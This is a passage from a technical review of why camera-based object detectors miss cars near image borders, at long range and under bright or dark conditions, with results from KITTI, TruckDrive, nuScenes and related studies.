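That band ran across the image, so it depended on height rather than lateral position, but padding can also treat left and right differently. When a network halves its feature maps and the image size does not divide suitably, the network uses the padded zeros only at the left and top. Networks with five such halving steps, including the common ResNet classifiers, avoid this only if the width and height are each one more than a multiple of 32. With mirrored padding, the traffic-light detector still had trouble at the right and bottom borders, which the group attributes to the uneven padding. The same mechanism could make a car detector weaker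 on one side, but nobody has shown that it caused the blind spots in Dreossi and colleagues' pictures.

### Is it the place or the car?

Detectors generally do worse near the border of the image. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divided images into five nested zones and calculated AP separately for the objects centred in each. All 13 detector set-ups tested on COCO scored lowest in the outermost zone and highest in the innermost. The gap was smallest for YOLOv5-m, at 10.7 points, and largest for two transformer detectors, DETR (15.9) and Deformable DETR (14.9). The innermost zone covers only 4% of the image, yet every detector's AP for the whole image was higher than its AP in any of the four zones that make up the other 96%.

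For lateral position, a split into five upright strips is more useful. These are the scores of one detector, GFocal, trained separately for each dataset:

| Photographs | Far left | Left | Middle | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (VOC) | 38.2 | 46.7 | 55.5 | 45.1 | 42.9 |
| Everyday objects (COCO) | 35.0 | 39.1 | 42.5 | 39.3 | 35.9 |
| Heads and safety helmets | 54.0 | 51.5 | 47.8 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

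The score falls towards both sides in the everyday photographs but is highest on the far left in the helmet photographs, so the middle of an image is not inherently easier for a detector.

Size does not explain the difference either. When Zheng and colleagues compared objects of similar size, scores in the innermost and outermost zones still differed by more than 10 points. They then cut 14,976 objects out of their photographs, scaled them to one size and placed them in a three-by-three grid on a black background. GFocal now did worst in the central cell. But in every cell, objects from the middle of a photograph scored higher than objects from the border. On average, then, the scores depended on which objects had been near the border, not on the position itself.

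Objects at the border may be harder to detect because the frame often cuts them off, and they remain incomplete after being moved. Zheng and colleagues instead point to training, because photographers put their subjects in the middle, which leaves fewer training examples near the border. To test this, they reduced the number of training examples that counted as objects in one zone at a time. The gap in detection between centre and border widened when they did this at the border and reversed when they did it in the centre. The amount of training in each part of the image therefore affects detection, though this does not rule out an effect of incomplete objects.

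Padding plays a smaller part. When the group changed the padding in the last part of GFocal so that it treated all positions alike, the gap in score between the outermost and innermost zones fell from 12.7 to 10.8 points, but the score fell in every zone, including the outermost.

A more promising remedy is to accept looser matches near the border as training examples, so that the detector has more to learn from there. On VOC, this raised the score in the outermost zone from 34.3 to 37.6 and lowered the score in the innermost by 0.7 points. On COCO, the border score rose by only 0.1 points and the centre score fell by 0.9, so the scores became more even mainly because the centre got worse. With DINO, a transformer detector, a related method raised the border score on VOC from 47.1 to 47.4.

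All these photographs show everyday scenes, and objects' common positions are different in road images. Cars mostly keep to their lanes, so a detector's training images show few cars between lanes. Dreossi and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason why AlexNet missed cars in the middle of the road, but they did not test it by changing the training images. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Islam and others that networks that label every pixel do better on vehicles in the parts of the image where cars are common. This supports the suggestion but doesn't separate the effect of the number of training examples from the effects of other differences between those parts.

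An average over thousands of objects can also hide strong effects in single pictures. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector found it in some places, missed it in others and once called it a chair. Pasting leaves unnaturally sharp edges, which may contribute, but the edges were also there when the detector found the elephant. The background, however, changed as the elephant moved, and background can affect detection. In another picture, a different detector took a partly visible cat for a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the bounding box made no difference, but the detector recognised the cat when Rosenfeld and colleagues also blanked out everything else inside the box.

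Moving a car sideways across a road picture also changes the background behind it, so a test of position has to repeat the movement against many backgrounds. *ContextShift* (2026) tests how surroundings affect detection by recent detectors, including the transformer-based RF-DETR and D-FINE. This benchmark varies an object's surroundings, so it complements a test of position but cannot replace one.

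The pasted object also affected detections elsewhere in the image. In 29 images, Rosenfeld and colleagues counted the positions of the pasted object at which the detector's boxes for the original objects no longer matched well, using a threshold of 0.5. This happened at 4.5% of the positions where the pasted object covered none of the original objects. Whether a car is detected may therefore depend on where another vehicle is.

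### Cars at the side of the frame

A car further to the left or right also looks different, because the camera sees its side as well as its rear. The table gives the widths for a car 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, driving in the same direction as the ego vehicle and 3.5 m to its right, about one lane over. The camera's focal length is 721 pixels.

| Depth of the car's rear | Offset from image centre | Width of the rear | Width of the visible flank |
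|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 252 pixels | 130 pixels | 58 pixels |
| 20 m | 126 pixels | 65 pixels | 17 pixels |
| 50 m | 50 pixels | 26 pixels | 3 pixels |

At 50 m, the image shows little more than the rear of the car, whichever lane it is in. At 10 m, the side of a car in another lane fills nearly a third of its bounding box. In an image 1,242 pixels wide, the outer edge of the rear leaves the frame when the car is about 5 m ahead. A wide-angle lens would keep the car in view longer but bend its outline near the edge of the image. None of the experiments above separates the effect of this distortion, or of the viewing angle, from the other causes.

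The best evidence on objects cut off by the frame comes from vehicles with cameras on all sides. *Graph-DETR3D* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses nuScenes, a driving dataset with 10 classes of object, and reports separate results for objects where two neighbouring cameras' views overlap, since these objects lie at the side of both images and are often incomplete. FCOS3D, which processes each camera's image separately, had an mAP of 32.1 overall and 22.6 for these objects. For DETR3D, which processes all the images together, the figures were 32.5 and 23.3.

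Distance is unlikely to explain the loss, because objects cut off by the frame are usually close to the vehicle. However, these detectors have to locate each object in three dimensions, and Chen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to poor localisation. Some of the loss therefore comes from cars that the detector found but put in the wrong place. The figures also include pedestrians and other objects.

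Overlapping cameras should help, because one camera may show the part of the car that another cuts off. *DETR3D* (2021) reports that 9.7% of the objects in the nuScenes validation set lie in the overlaps, and that processing the images together raised the nuScenes detection score for these objects from 0.329 to 0.384. But this score combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed, so it can rise even if the detector misses just as many cars. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, DETR3D lost 9.2 points of mAP in the overlaps, almost as much as the 9.5 points lost by FCOS3D, which processes each image separately.

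Chen and colleagues attribute this to how DETR3D collects information. It looks up image features only at the estimated centre of each object, and the centre of a cut-off car often appears in just one of the two images. Graph-DETR3D also looks at points around the centre, which may be visible in the other image, and Chen and colleagues report a marked improvement in the overlaps. *ORA3D* (2022), which describes a network trained with special emphasis on the overlaps, also reports a large gain there. A second camera helps only where the views overlap and the network uses both.

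### From image columns to positions on the road

The effects of the grid, the padding and the frame all depend on a car's position in pixels. A column 252 pixels from the image centre corresponds to 3.5 m to the side at a depth of 10 m but 17.5 m at 50 m. A fixed part of the image where detection is weak therefore corresponds to a narrow wedge on the road that starts at the camera and widens with distance. A test that moves cars only sideways, at one depth, measures a single slice of this wedge.

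Suppose a detector detects cars poorly between 100 and 120 pixels to the right of the image centre. A car one lane to the right crosses these columns as the ego vehicle closes in from about 25 m to 21 m. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this takes 0.4 seconds, and the detector can also detect the car before and after the crossing.

A crossing car on a collision course may stay at the same position in the image, so the detector may not get a chance to detect it at another. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s, another car approaches from the right at 10 m/s, and they will collide in two seconds. The other car is 30 m ahead and 20 m to the side. One second later, it is 15 m ahead and 10 m to the side. The ratio of the two distances is unchanged, so the car is still 481 pixels from the centre of the image. As long as neither vehicle turns or changes speed, the car grows in the image without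 moving across it. If the car is in a weak spot, where the detector is more likely to miss it, it can stay there until the collision. The traffic-light detector had a weak spot at a fixed height, but no experiment described here tests for one with crossing cars.

A car straddling two lanes, 1.75 m to the side at a depth of 20 m, appears 63 pixels from the centre, in the same column as a car in the middle of the next lane at 40 m. The straddling car looks twice as large and has a lane marking running underneath it. Training images contain many cars in that column, but rarely with this combination. Shifting the images doesn't add it, because the whole scene moves and the car stays in its lane. Pasting cars between the lanes would add it. The picture generator of Dreossi and colleagues can do this, but their retraining experiments did not measure the benefit for straddling cars separately.

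A car cutting in from close range starts at the side of the frame, often partly outside it, and then straddles the lanes before it is directly ahead. The nuScenes results are relevant to the first stage, but they cover all objects together, not cars separately. AlexNet's mid-road misses in a few synthetic pictures are relevant to the second, but AlexNet is a classifier rather than a detector, and the cars it missed were at least 40 m away.

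## Why are distant cars missed?

Distant cars are hard to detect mainly because they fill few pixels. Most networks also shrink the image, train on few examples of distant cars, and have to place a small box very precisely before the detection counts as correct. A better camera can provide more pixels, but the other causes lie in the network, its training data and the scoring rules.

### How many pixels does a distant car fill?

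The focal length of 721 pixels in the earlier examples is that of KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car around Karlsruhe in Germany and a standard test for car detectors since 2012. Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026), in *TruckDrive*, released a newer dataset for highway trucks, which need 150 to 200 m to stop from 120 km/h. Its cameras take 8-megapixel images, 3,848 pixels wide and 2,168 high. They have several focal lengths, but Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *Telescope*, use a single value of 3,304 pixels. The pinhole formula then gives these heights, in pixels, for a car 1.5 m high:

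| Depth | KITTI | TruckDrive | TruckDrive, shrunk to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 36 | 165 | 55 |
| 60 m | 18 | 83 | 28 |
| 100 m | 11 | 50 | 17 |
| 250 m | 4 | 20 | 7 |

The last column accounts for downsampling. Ghilotti and colleagues report that limited computing power forces camera-based networks to downsample the images by a factor of three. If that factor applies to both width and height, a car in the TruckDrive images is only about 1.5 times as large as in KITTI after downsampling, compared with 4.6 times before.

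The number of pixels on the car falls with the square of the distance. In KITTI, the rear of a car 1.8 m wide covers about 1,560 pixels at 30 m and 140 at 100 m. A European number plate, 52 cm by 11 cm, measures about 12 by 3 pixels at 30 m and 4 by 1 at 100 m. At 100 m, the image still shows the car's outline and perhaps a dark window above a lighter body, but hardly any of the parts that distinguish a car from a sign or bush of the same size.

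### From eleven pixels to a third of a cell

Convolutional detectors compute their feature maps at several resolutions, often an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the image's width and height. For KITTI, the height of the car in cells of each map is:

| Depth | Pixels in the image | Map at 1/8 | Map at 1/16 | Map at 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 36 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 60 m | 18 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
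| 100 m | 11 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

At 100 m, the car takes up about 14% of the area of one cell in the coarsest map. The cell's values also represent the road, the verge and any other vehicle in the remaining 86%. Each cell draws on pixels well beyond its own square, so some information about the car remains, but the car contributes much less than its surroundings.

The finer maps keep more of the car, but they come from earlier layers of the network, which respond to simple patterns such as edges. Many detectors therefore enlarge the coarse maps and combine them with the fine ones in a feature pyramid. A map at a quarter of the image's resolution would give the distant car 2.7 cells instead of the 1.4 it gets at an eighth, but would have four times as many cells to process.

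Transformers have a similar problem because they first cut the image into square patches. Ewen and colleagues use an image encoder (the part of the network that computes the features) with an input of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and patches of 14 by 14. If the whole TruckDrive image is squeezed into that square input, a car at 250 m is about 9 pixels high and 6 wide, and fills less than a third of one patch.

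### Too little practice on distant cars

A detector also needs to learn from examples of cars that appear small in the image. Ghilotti and colleagues note that three-dimensional labels beyond 80 m are rare in earlier driving datasets. Their own dataset has three-dimensional labels up to 400 m and two-dimensional boxes up to 1 km. Ewen and colleagues found that objects beyond 150 m still fill only a small fraction of the pixels in that dataset's training images, although all distances are well represented in the number of objects.

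The training procedure can further reduce the number of useful examples. RetinaNet, the one-stage detector described earlier, compares a fixed grid of boxes with the labels. In its standard settings, the smallest boxes cover 1,024 pixels. A car 11 pixels high and 13 wide covers 143, so even a grid box that contains the whole car has an IoU of only 143 / 1,024 = 0.14 with it. The usual rule treats a grid box as an example of the object if the IoU is at least 0.5 and as background if it is below 0.4. Applied strictly, this rule would train the network to classify the distant car as background. Many programs make an exception for the grid box that fits best, which gives the distant car one positive example, whereas a large car has several. Enlarging the image before training also helps, because the car then covers more of a grid box.

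Distant cars without labels have the same effect, because the training program treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background. KITTI's annotators marked some areas with distant objects as "don't care", and the benchmark ignores detections there, but a training program ignores these areas only if it is set up to. TruckDrive's labels combine human annotation with the output of a two-dimensional detector. A distant car that both the annotators and the detector missed would be absent from the training labels and from the test.

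One experiment in *Telescope* shows roughly how much training matters when the number of pixels stays the same. Ewen and colleagues kept the images and the image encoder unchanged and added de-noising, which randomly shifts and resizes the true boxes and gives them to the detector as extra starting guesses to correct. Every labelled object, however small, then provides additional practice. The mAP rose from 0.17 to 0.29 beyond 250 m (about 70%) and from 0.52 to 0.69 within 50 m (about 30%). Some of this gain must come from better-fitting boxes, since de-noising trains the detector to correct them. Still, a good part of the original weakness at long range was evidently not due to a lack of pixels.

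### Haze, blur and compression

Haze reduces the contrast between a car and its background. For a depth d and a visibility V, which is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains,

remaining contrast = e^(−3d / V)

When visibility is 1 km, a car keeps 74% of its contrast at 100 m and 47% at 250 m. When visibility is 10 km, it keeps 97% and 93% at the same distances. Haze can therefore matter a lot on a misty day, but it explains very little of the drop in detection at 100 m in clear weather.

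Blur has a fixed width in pixels, so it does more harm to cars that appear small in the image. A blur 3 pixels wide is 8% of the height of a car at 30 m in KITTI and 28% at 100 m. Turning adds motion blur. If the ego vehicle turns at 10 degrees per second and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the image shifts by 0.1 degrees, which is about 1 pixel for the KITTI camera and 6 pixels for the TruckDrive camera. A longer lens magnifies this motion blur as much as it magnifies the car.

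Compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of a distant car's image. JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The nearer of the two cars covers an area of about 24 blocks, and the farther one about two.

These figures come from geometry and optics and do not measure how many cars a detector would miss. Ghilotti and colleagues attribute the weak signal from distant objects to atmospheric attenuation and limited sensor resolution, so their results by distance reflect both.

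### When the box is there but the car counts as missed

If a predicted box has the right size but sits s pixels too far to one side of a car w pixels wide, then

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

If a predicted box is the right size but 3 pixels too far to one side, its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is 37 / 43 = 0.86 for a car 40 pixels wide and 9 / 15 = 0.60 for a car 12 pixels wide. In KITTI, these widths correspond to depths of about 32 and 108 m. KITTI requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars, so the distant car counts as missed. With a threshold of 0.5, both cars would count as detected. To reach 0.7, the sideways error must stay below 18% of the car's width, which is about 7 pixels for the near car and 2 for the distant one.

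At 108 m, an error of 3 pixels is about 45 cm on the road, so a planner could usually still tell which lane the car is in. Part of the reported decline with distance therefore comes from rejecting boxes that would have been good enough to act on. This applies particularly to COCO-style mAP, which averages results over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

KITTI also leaves cars that appear small in the image out of its score, so they count as neither hits nor misses. The minimum box height is 40 pixels in the "easy" category and 25 pixels in the "moderate" and "hard" categories. For a car 1.5 m high, these limits correspond to depths of 27 and 43 m. A detector can therefore get an excellent KITTI score even if it misses nearly all cars at 80 m.

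Tests of three-dimensional detection often require instead that the predicted centre lie within a set distance of the true one on the ground, typically 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m, with the score averaged over these limits. The limits do not grow with the car's distance, but errors in estimated depth do. In KITTI, misjudging the height of a car by one pixel changes the estimated depth by less than 1 m at 30 m and by 8 to 10 m at 100 m. On TruckDrive, a recent single-camera depth network, UniDepthV2, was off by 2.7 m on average within 50 m and by 28 m between 150 and 250 m. A detector can therefore draw an accurate box around a distant car in the image, but the car still counts as missed if the depth error is too large.

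In *EviScope*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured recall by counting an object as found if the detector had placed any prediction within 2 m of it, however low the prediction's score. Their detector uses radar as well as cameras, but they also report results for objects from which the radar received no return in the current frame. For these objects, recall was 82.0% in the nearest distance band and 72.2% at 100 to 150 m. In the same far band, the detector's mAP was 8.6. mAP also uses tighter distance limits and gives rare classes the same weight as cars, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many distant objects had a prediction nearby whose score was too low. This was also the most common kind of miss that Miller and colleagues counted in everyday photographs.

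### Results at each distance

Ghilotti and colleagues trained four two-dimensional detectors on TruckDrive, all using camera images alone. The table gives their mAP in percent.

| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 41.2 | 24.7 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| YOLO11x | 36.3 | 29.4 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| ViTDet | 58.3 | 51.8 | 33.9 | 3.3 |
| DINO | 63.9 | 54.6 | 43.2 | 15.3 |

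Every detector's score falls with distance, but at very different rates. Between the first distance band and the third, YOLO11x loses more than three quarters of its score and DINO loses about a third. The images and labels are the same, so the detectors' design and training must account for much of this difference.

*Telescope* reports results on the same dataset, again with cameras alone:

| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
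|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 33.5 | 23.9 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| RFLA (for small objects) | 50.1 | 32.0 | 23.9 | 18.5 |
| Telescope | 60.8 | 50.7 | 33.5 | 32.6 |

Ewen and colleagues describe this as a 76% improvement beyond 250 m, from 18.5 to 32.6. However, at distances up to 250 m, DINO scores far lower in their paper than in the TruckDrive paper, although Mario Bijelic and Felix Heide worked on both. Ewen and colleagues used a fixed input size of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and report six classes of object instead of nine, which may explain some of the difference. Compared with DINO's scores in the TruckDrive paper, Telescope's would be lower at every distance up to 250 m. Telescope's lead beyond 250 m is more secure, because its score there is nearly double DINO's or higher in both comparisons.

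The distance bands are also approximate. Where lidar and radar are unreliable, distance has to be estimated from the height of the box and an average height for the class, which Ewen and colleagues set at 1.89 m for cars. A car 1.5 m high at a depth of 200 m has a box 25 pixels high, so the formula places it at about 252 m, in the farthest band. For cars, "beyond 250 m" therefore means "less than 25 pixels high in the original image". By coincidence, KITTI also excludes cars below this height.

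On Argoverse 2, a dataset recorded at a focal length of 1,682 pixels, Telescope's mAP was 26.8% within 50 m, 10.4% at 50 to 150 m and 3.6% at 150 to 250 m. It did better than the three other detectors tested on that dataset, but its results on TruckDrive do not hold for every camera and set of labels.

Three-dimensional detectors must also estimate where the object is on the road. *Foundation4D* (2026) describes an NVIDIA network that processes video from six cameras, without radar or lidar. In *Horizon3D*, Bang, Baek and colleagues (2026) combine cameras with radar and test on TruckScenes, another dataset recorded from a truck. The table compares both with two of the detectors that Ghilotti and colleagues trained.

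| Detector | Sensors | mAP in percent, by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Far3D on TruckDrive | Cameras | 35.5 (0–50 m), 11.1 (50–150 m), 0.3 (150–250 m) |
| BEVFusion on TruckDrive | Cameras and lidar | 32.3 (0–50 m), 22.8 (50–150 m), 22.7 (150–250 m) |
| Foundation4D | Cameras | 52.2 (0–64 m), 40.4 (0–108 m), 11.2 (108–200 m) |
| Horizon3D | Cameras and radar | 36.5 (0–25 m), 23.3 (25–50 m), 17.0 (50–100 m), 8.9 (100–150 m) |

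The datasets, classes and distance bands differ, so only the two TruckDrive rows can be compared directly. In those rows, the camera-only detector, Far3D, is slightly ahead within 50 m but practically useless beyond 150 m. DINO also uses only cameras, but it reaches 43.2% beyond 150 m when it only has to draw boxes in the image. Although the two scores measure different things, a gap this wide suggests that Far3D fails largely because it estimates depth poorly.

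The Foundation4D scores are averages over five classes (cars, people, riders, buses and heavy trucks), and the other scores are averages over more, so none of these figures is for cars alone. *Foundation4D* does report cars separately in a related task, in which the network divides the space around the vehicle into 20 cm cubes and labels the occupied ones. For cars, the overlap between predicted and true cubes was 21.8% in the first 50 m ahead and 7.0% in the next 50 m. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) cites an AP of only 7.0 for cars at 60 to 100 m on nuScenes for CRN, a detector that combines radar and cameras.

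### More pixels or a longer lens

A larger input image is the most direct remedy. In tests with an early version of Foundation4D, doubling the width and height from 518 to 1,036 pixels raised mAP from 27.5% to 31.7%, averaged over all distances. The larger image has four times as many pixels, so a transformer that compares every patch with every other one makes sixteen times as many comparisons. Foundation4D limits the computation by shrinking its feature maps before combining them across cameras and time, but the detector can still use the finer maps.

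Many three-dimensional detectors also place their features on a grid that maps the road from above. Doubling the range in every direction quadruples the area of this grid, so the grid must have either four times as many cells or larger ones. When Ghilotti and colleagues extended UniAD, an end-to-end driving network, to an area of 250 by 250 m, its grid had 200 by 200 cells, each 1.25 m wide. At that size, a car 1.8 m wide is only about one and a half cells wide.

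A telephoto lens enlarges distant cars without adding pixels to the image, but it narrows the view. Doubling KITTI's focal length would make the car at 100 m 22 pixels high instead of 11 and reduce the horizontal field of view from about 81 to 47 degrees. A car in the next lane would start to leave the frame when it is about 10 m ahead instead of 5 m. Vehicles therefore carry a telephoto camera in addition to a wide-angle one, as the test vehicles for TruckDrive and Foundation4D do. The vehicle's computer then has another image to process, and the cameras must stay precisely aligned. Ghilotti and colleagues checked their cameras' alignment to within 0.015 degrees, which is just under one pixel at a focal length of 3,304 pixels.

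### Enlarging the region near the horizon

Telescope keeps the wide image but redistributes its pixels. It first runs a small version of the image, 512 by 512 pixels, through the network to estimate where the distant objects are. The result is a centre and a radius R. It then warps the full-resolution image around that centre and shrinks the warped image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels for detection. With coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, a point at distance r from the centre moves to

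new distance = (1 − w) × r + w × tanh(2r), where w = (1 − r/R)²

for r less than R, and it stays where it is beyond that. Close to the centre, w is almost 1 and tanh(2r) is almost 2r, so a car there becomes twice as wide and twice as high. Suppose R is 1. A point at a distance of 0.1 moves out to 0.18, while one at 0.5 moves only to 0.57. Since everything in between has to fit, the warp squeezes objects around 0.5 to about 70% of their length in the direction away from the centre.

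Adding the warp raised mAP beyond 250 m from 0.29 to 0.33 but lowered it within 50 m from 0.69 to 0.61, leaving the overall score at 0.50. The image encoder and de-noising had together reached 0.29 beyond 250 m without the warp, so they account for most of Telescope's lead over the earlier detectors. FOVEA, an earlier warping method, scored only 0.005 beyond 250 m in the same comparison, so enlargement alone does not guarantee success. The loss at close range is a serious drawback for a vehicle that must also react to cars cutting in.

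Warping the image and converting the boxes back take little time. In a test with 100 boxes, warping took about 2 milliseconds and converting took about 17.

### Combining several frames

A car that is too faint to recognise in one image may be recognisable from several. With the network unchanged, Foundation4D's mAP rose from 37.0% with two moments in time to 47.0% with 32, which span about two seconds. Using 48 moments added only another 0.6 points. Lyu and colleagues trained separate versions of their radar and camera detector, which scored 22.4 with two frames, 24.0 with four and 25.9 with eight. Both comparisons average over all distances, so they don't show how much of the gain came from distant cars.

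Part of the benefit may not be available on the road. When tested on nuScenes, Foundation4D processed a whole window of video at once, and its predictions for a given moment could draw on later frames, which a moving vehicle would not yet have.

Other cars also move between frames. A car with a closing speed of 30 m/s comes 3 m nearer in a tenth of a second, so features from the earlier frame end up in the wrong place unless the network corrects for this movement. In one part of Horizon3D, correcting for each object's estimated speed raised mAP from 21.6 to 23.0. The correction needs a fairly accurate speed estimate, which is harder to get for a car only a few pixels wide.

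### Adding radar

Radar measures distance directly, so it helps where camera-only 3D detection is weakest, in estimating distance. On TruckScenes, Bang and colleagues report an mAP of 24.1 for Horizon3D and 10.7 for the camera-only Far3D, using the same type of image encoder and image size. The two detectors differ in design as well as sensors, so radar may not account for the whole difference.

How much radar helps with missed cars depends on where its data enters the network. Beuck and colleagues describe an earlier method, CenterFusion, that attaches radar returns to objects already found in the camera image. CenterFusion greatly improved the estimated speeds but hardly raised mAP, because it cannot add a car that the camera-based part has missed. Horizon3D proposes locations from radar and camera features independently, so either sensor can flag an object.

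Radar returns also become sparser with distance. Lyu and colleagues found that 72.6% of the cars at 100 to 150 m in TruckScenes had no radar return in the current frame, compared with 23.4% of the trucks. For cars without a return, the detector has to rely on the image or on earlier frames.

Lyu and colleagues also tried to make better use of the returns that do exist, by using them to choose where and in which frames the detector samples its features. A gain at long range appeared in the first training runs but not in later ones. Over seven pairs of runs, the change in mAP was −0.27, with a standard error of 0.22. Many of the comparisons above, including those for Telescope's warp and for image size, appear to rest on one training run each, so any small differences they show deserve little weight.

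## Do bright scenes cause misses, and are dark ones worse?

Very bright and very dark images can both make a detector miss a car. Which is worse depends largely on how the image was produced. When software edits a daytime photo, brightening it usually destroys more detail than darkening it. But a camera used in the dark also produces noise and blur, which darkening a daytime photo does not reproduce.

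Part of the confusion comes from the word "bright", which can refer to:

- a finished picture whose pixel values someone has multiplied by a factor
- an overexposed picture, for which the sensor collected too much light
- a picture with a strong light in it, such as a low sun, headlights or a flashing beacon
- a pale car in front of a pale background, in a picture that may be perfectly exposed

Many tests cover only one of these. *RESBev* (2026), a study of networks that map a vehicle's surroundings from camera images, multiplies its images by 1.3, 1.8 or 2.2 for "bright" versions and by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3 for "dark" ones. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of deliberately degraded driving images, treats overexposure, underexposure, glare, low light, sensor noise and motion blur as separate problems. Its baseline model estimates how badly an image is degraded. Those estimates correlated fairly well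 with the severity of underexposure (0.77) but not with that of sensor noise (−0.16).

A pale car against a pale background has low contrast. If a white van has a pixel value of 215 and the sky behind it 220, they differ by only 5 levels, even in a well-exposed picture. Brightening the picture soon erases this difference, and darkening it shrinks it further. A black car on wet asphalt has the same problem at low pixel values.

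### Why brightening a picture erases edges

Pixel values in an ordinary picture run from 0 to 255. Suppose a car has the value 180 and the sky behind it 220. Brightening the picture by multiplying by 1.5 gives 270 and 330, but both become 255, the maximum, so the edge between car and sky disappears. This loss is called clipping, and it can't be undone because the picture no longer contains any difference between the two. Darkening the picture by multiplying by 0.5 gives 90 and 110. This halves the difference from 40 to 20, but doubling the values would restore it.

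Darkening also destroys detail through rounding, but mainly in areas that were already dark. The table also includes a car in deep shadow, with a value of 8 on a road with a value of 10.

| Factor | Pale car and sky | Car and road in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 255 and 255 | 18 and 22 |
| 1.5 | 255 and 255 | 12 and 15 |
| 0.5 | 90 and 110 | 4 and 5 |
| 0.3 | 54 and 66 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.1 | 18 and 22 | 1 and 1 |

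In daytime pictures, skies, pale cars and sunlit roads are often near the top of the brightness scale, so even a factor slightly above 1 clips them. The largest factor in *RESBev*, 2.2, clips every value above 115, which is more than half of the scale. The smallest, 0.3, compresses the scale into about 77 levels but still leaves an edge in both columns of the table. An edited "bright" set can therefore be harder than a "dark" one because of the factors chosen.

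In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) measured how clipping affects detection on 100 images from KITTI. They multiplied the pixel values by 1.5 to 4, clipped them and ran six versions of the detector YOLOv10 on the results without retraining. The table gives the F1 score in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so both misses and false alarms lower it.

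| Version, smallest to largest | Unclipped | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 3 | × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 42.0 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| s | 42.1 | 36.5 | 34.3 | 23.6 | 16.6 |
| m | 45.9 | 40.8 | 42.3 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| b | 51.2 | 43.5 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| l | 56.3 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| x | 62.3 | 44.9 | 42.2 | 35.4 | 27.1 |

Clipping lowered every score, but very unevenly. At a factor of 4, versions s, l and x lost more than half of their score, while n, m and b lost less than a fifth. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest version was among those that lost less. Such different results are hard to explain within one family of networks, and the test used only 100 images. The scores also cover all of KITTI's object classes, not only cars. The experiment is decent evidence that clipping hurts detection, but it doesn't reliably show how many cars a detector would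 miss. It also didn't include darkened images.

Earlier work had both brightened and darkened images. *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2022) lists the ways a vehicle's camera can fail and describes software that imitates them. The researchers applied 130 settings, ten of them for brightness, to KITTI images and ran six car detectors on the results. Large changes in brightness drastically reduced average precision (AP). AP also fell for the two detectors that use a pair of cameras, even though the researchers had altered the images from only one camera. FastBox, the only detector trained on images with randomly varied brightness and contrast, was slightly less affected than the other three single-camera detectors.

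That last result hints at a second reason why edited pictures cause misses. Even a picture that loses no information to clipping can look unlike the pictures on which the detector trained. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, came close to isolating this effect. They simulated about 5,000 city scenes in daylight and the lens, sensor and processing of the camera photographing them. In one test, they raised each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power of 0.1. This turns a very dark 0.01 into 0.63 and leaves 1 at 1, so the picture becomes extremely pale without clipping. A detector trained from scratch on such pictures found cars as well as one trained on pictures with a moderate, adaptive correction. In this test, then, the added brightness did no harm when the detail survived and the detector had trained on similar pictures.

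### Why real darkness is different

Light reaches a camera sensor as photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Suppose that in daylight a pixel showing the road collects 10,000 photons and a pixel showing a slightly darker car collects 8,000. The difference of 2,000 is about 20 times the random variation of 100. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 80, and the difference of 20 is only about twice the variation of 10. In that dimmer light, many pixels on the car will look brighter than some on the road.

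Multiplying the daylight picture by 0.01 would darken it without changing this ratio of 20 to 1, apart from rounding. Amplifying the signal from the dark scene would brighten the picture but amplify the noise equally. The sensor's electronics also add some noise, which matters most when there are few photons.

A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects. In the KITTI camera's image, a car crossing at 15 m/s, 30 m away, moves 360 pixels per second. An exposure of 16 milliseconds, about the longest possible at 60 frames per second, blurs its edges over nearly 6 pixels. At 0.12 milliseconds, which can be enough in bright daylight, the blur is a twentieth of a pixel.

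Ceccarelli and Secci tested noise and blur separately from brightness. AP fell steadily as they added noise. At one blur setting, no detector had an AP above 60%, although a person could still make out the cars. On the clean images, at least three of the detectors had an AP of 87% to 89%.

Detection at night is also difficult on real roads. In the test by Taylor, Picón and Dhakal described earlier, keeping YOLOv8x's misses low led to far more false alarms at night than in fog, rain, snow or sand. But the night images came from a different dataset, so darkness may not account for the whole difference.

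### Too much light or too little?

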